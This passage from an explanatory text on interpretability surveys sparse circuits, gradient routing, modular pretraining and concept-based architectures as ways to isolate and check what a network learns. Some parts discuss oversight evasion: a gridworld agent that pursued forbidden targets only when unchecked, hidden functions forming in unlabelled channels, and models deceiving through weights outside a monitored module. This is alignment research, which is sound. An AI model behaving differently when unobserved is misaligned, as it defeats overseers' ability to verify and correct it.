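The researchers used a second circuit to predict an error the model would make. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 100 tokens give only 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is the best evidence that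 sparse training makes a language model easier to check, because the researchers found the failure by understanding the mechanism. However, the components they described had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and others that they left out had 1,217 more. They doubted that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. At that rate, matching a $100 million training run would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They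 do not expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier.

One benefit of these models, as *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains, is that an inspector can be sure that the interactions are sparse and that there are no interference weights, the accidental connections that can mislead someone reading an ordinary model. But a sparse network is not necessarily modular, since a few connections per neuron can still link everything together over many layers. When leogao (2025) posted the work on the Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked how it would extend to things such as a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

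Using sparse models to study existing models might require less compute. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other kind of mark. They suggest training a sparse model this way on a narrow subject such as deception, to provide evidence for a safety case. But it would have the same weakness as a transcoder, since it might match the original model only on text like its training text.

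### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit can look convincing but misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but the deletion method could also produce circuits for things the model doesn't do. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed this task with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of predicting "he" or "she".

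In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name also works. Many of the circuits nearly always failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right. An inspector relying on such a circuit would wrongly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. Drori attributes the failures to the deletion method, not to sparse training. Drori had also made the circuits smaller by setting deleted activations to zero instead of to their averages.

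Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights without first choosing a task. They switched off one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters. A rule passed only if restoring the weight where the rule applied undid at least three quarters of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than a quarter. The rule also had to keep working on new text.

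| Model | Share of weights set to zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code model | about 99% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse story model | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary story model | none | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | none | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12–31% for sparse models, which is higher than these results from the strictest test. Even so, sparse training clearly helps, because weights that are zero need no explanation. An inspector of OpenAI's code model would start with only 1% of the weights, but about 85% of those would still have no reliable rule.

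Researchers have also trained larger sparse models, but with looser limits on how many weights can be nonzero. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in mathematical proofs, and sets at most 90% of their weights to zero.

Limiting activations may involve a smaller trade-off than limiting weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer could be active on any token. Given short descriptions of the neurons, another model was 87% accurate at telling which texts activated them. Accuracy was 61% for the neurons of an ordinary model with the same loss and one-eighth as many neurons, and guessing would give 50%. When the researchers trained an ordinary layer to imitate one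 of the sparse model's layers, each neuron in the copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons, much as the theory of superposition predicts. This approach produces readable neurons, but it doesn't divide them into modules, and nobody has shown that the result holds for large models.

### Choosing where knowledge goes

Gradient routing is an attempt to control where a few important things form in a network, without having to understand the whole network. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues multiplied these changes by a mask that depends on the example. Text about viruses, for instance, then changes only the weights reserved for virology, which developers can later delete. Cloud and colleagues argue that controlling a few safety-critical properties in this way might be enough for significant guarantees.

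In one demonstration, researchers restricted what a model learned from the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that coordinate without being routed there, an effect the researchers call absorption.

Their early results on dangerous knowledge were rough. They routed 20 words related to virology to a small set of neurons in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on general text even more than on biology text, so the neurons were clearly used for other text too. They then retrained the model briefly on general text, and then on two biology examples to see whether the knowledge would return. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology text but only 0.03 higher on general text.

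*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a successor from researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic, works much better. It adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every MLP layer. Text on a subject switches on that subject's module and always updates it. Developers can later remove any combination of modules, with the aim of matching a model that never saw text on the removed subjects.

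The researchers score a model by the percentage of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance. A modular story model with 26 million parameters scored 94% on general stories and 95% on the subjects it kept. Separate models trained without the unwanted stories scored 96% on both. On one removed subject, the modular model still scored 61% and the separately trained model 65%, since general stories teach a model a good deal about any subject. In another experiment, the score on general stories stayed at around 88% as the number of subjects varied from four to 20.

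The approach also worked in an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Fine-tuning on 512 passages restored about as little of the missing knowledge as it taught a model that had never seen it, and much less than it restored after ordinary unlearning. The results stayed close to those of separately trained models at sizes up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues produced five versions of the model in one training run, which would otherwise have taken five runs.

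This is the strongest evidence so far that developers can train useful modules without giving up much. It also makes it easier to check whether removal worked, because developers can compare the result with the separately trained model. They have no such comparison for an aim, because nobody knows how to train an otherwise identical model that is certain to lack it. The modules are also still ordinary networks inside, so they are no easier to interpret.

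### Experts and named concepts

Mixtures of experts build separate parts into the architecture. An expert has no effect on tokens that the router doesn't send to it, which is a clearer boundary than any penalty produces. These models also lose little capability. Korznikov and colleagues point out that they routinely have 8 to 64 times the MLP width of an ordinary model without a proportional rise in computation.

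But all the experts read from and write to the same residual stream, and ordinary training doesn't assign them separate tasks. Some of their neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the router. Korznikov and colleagues cite research in which the units in these models remain polysemantic, although Tigges and colleagues found most of the neurons readable in one recent model. Some designs aim for more specialised experts. MONET, described by Golechha and colleagues, trains each expert to have a single meaning without anyone assigning its task, while DEMix gives each expert one domain of text.

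In a different architecture, the network first scores each of a list of concepts that people have named, then computes its answer from those scores. The agents in which Delfosse and colleagues first found the Pong flaw worked this way, and the startup Guide Labs applies the idea of named concepts to language models. If the answer depends only on a short list of scores, those scores are a narrow interface that people can read.

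The labels still need checking, because a score can carry information that its label doesn't describe. A score for "politeness" might be 0.801 in real use and 0.802 in a test, and later layers could respond to the difference. Rounding the scores would prevent this, but the model would also lose information. A language model also represents more things than a short list of labels can cover. If designers add an unlabelled channel for the rest, a hidden function could form there.

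### Could the same function form elsewhere?

A network with a module labelled "virology" could also learn virology in its other weights, much as the networks of Csordás and colleagues learned addition twice.

Cloud and colleagues tested this with a small model trained on children's stories, some of which mentioned forests or trees. They compared gradient routing with separate experts like those in DEMix, one for forest stories and one for the rest. When they left some forest stories unlabelled, removing the forest expert did not make the model any worse at forest stories, because the other expert had learned from the unlabelled ones. With gradient routing, removing the reserved neurons did make the model worse at forest stories, and more so than deleting the labelled stories from the training data. But gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, especially when they routed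 more of the text.

Their explanation is absorption. The reserved neurons stay active on unlabelled stories, so they already supply much of the correct output. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the reserved neurons supply 0.9. With a squared error, the gradient that trains other neurons to learn the same thing is only a tenth of what it would be if the reserved neurons were off. The separate forest expert was off for unlabelled stories, so the other expert received the full gradient for learning about forests.

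*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) directly measured the leakage from unlabelled text in a small bilingual model and found it minimal, though the method used computing power less efficiently. Roland and colleagues deliberately allow some leakage. In their experiments, text on a sensitive subject also had a 30% or 50% chance of updating the shared weights, which makes the model better at the subject but isolates that knowledge less cleanly. An inspector therefore can't assume that a module contains everything the model knows about its subject.

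Researchers can check whether information assigned to one part of a network is duplicated elsewhere. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, with half of them reserved for the digits 0–4 and the other half for 5–9. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all the digits from the second half alone. For 0–4 it produced almost the same blurry image every time, which suggests that little or no information about those digits had leaked into that half. This is good evidence, but the test used only one decoder and looked only for information the researchers could name.

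Their most relevant experiment for alignment involved an agent on a 5×5 grid with two kinds of target, diamonds and ghosts. The researchers wanted the agent to seek only diamonds, but they could see which target it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which targets they could check. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided ghosts when someone could check and went to nearby ghosts when nobody could. Santos-Grueiro describes this conditional behaviour, and here it arose without anyone training for it directly. The researchers used gradient routing to send what the agent learned from checked episodes to a diamond module or a ghost module. When they ran the diamond module alone, the agent headed for diamonds even when nobody could check. With checks on 5% of targets, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many checks.

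In this experiment the researchers knew both aims in advance and had labelled examples of each. Developers could similarly collect examples of deception and reserve a module for it in a language model, and absorption might bring related, unlabelled behaviour into that module. But they can't route an aim they don't know about, because they have no examples of it. Even if the reserved module stayed inactive in every test, the model might still deceive users through its other weights.
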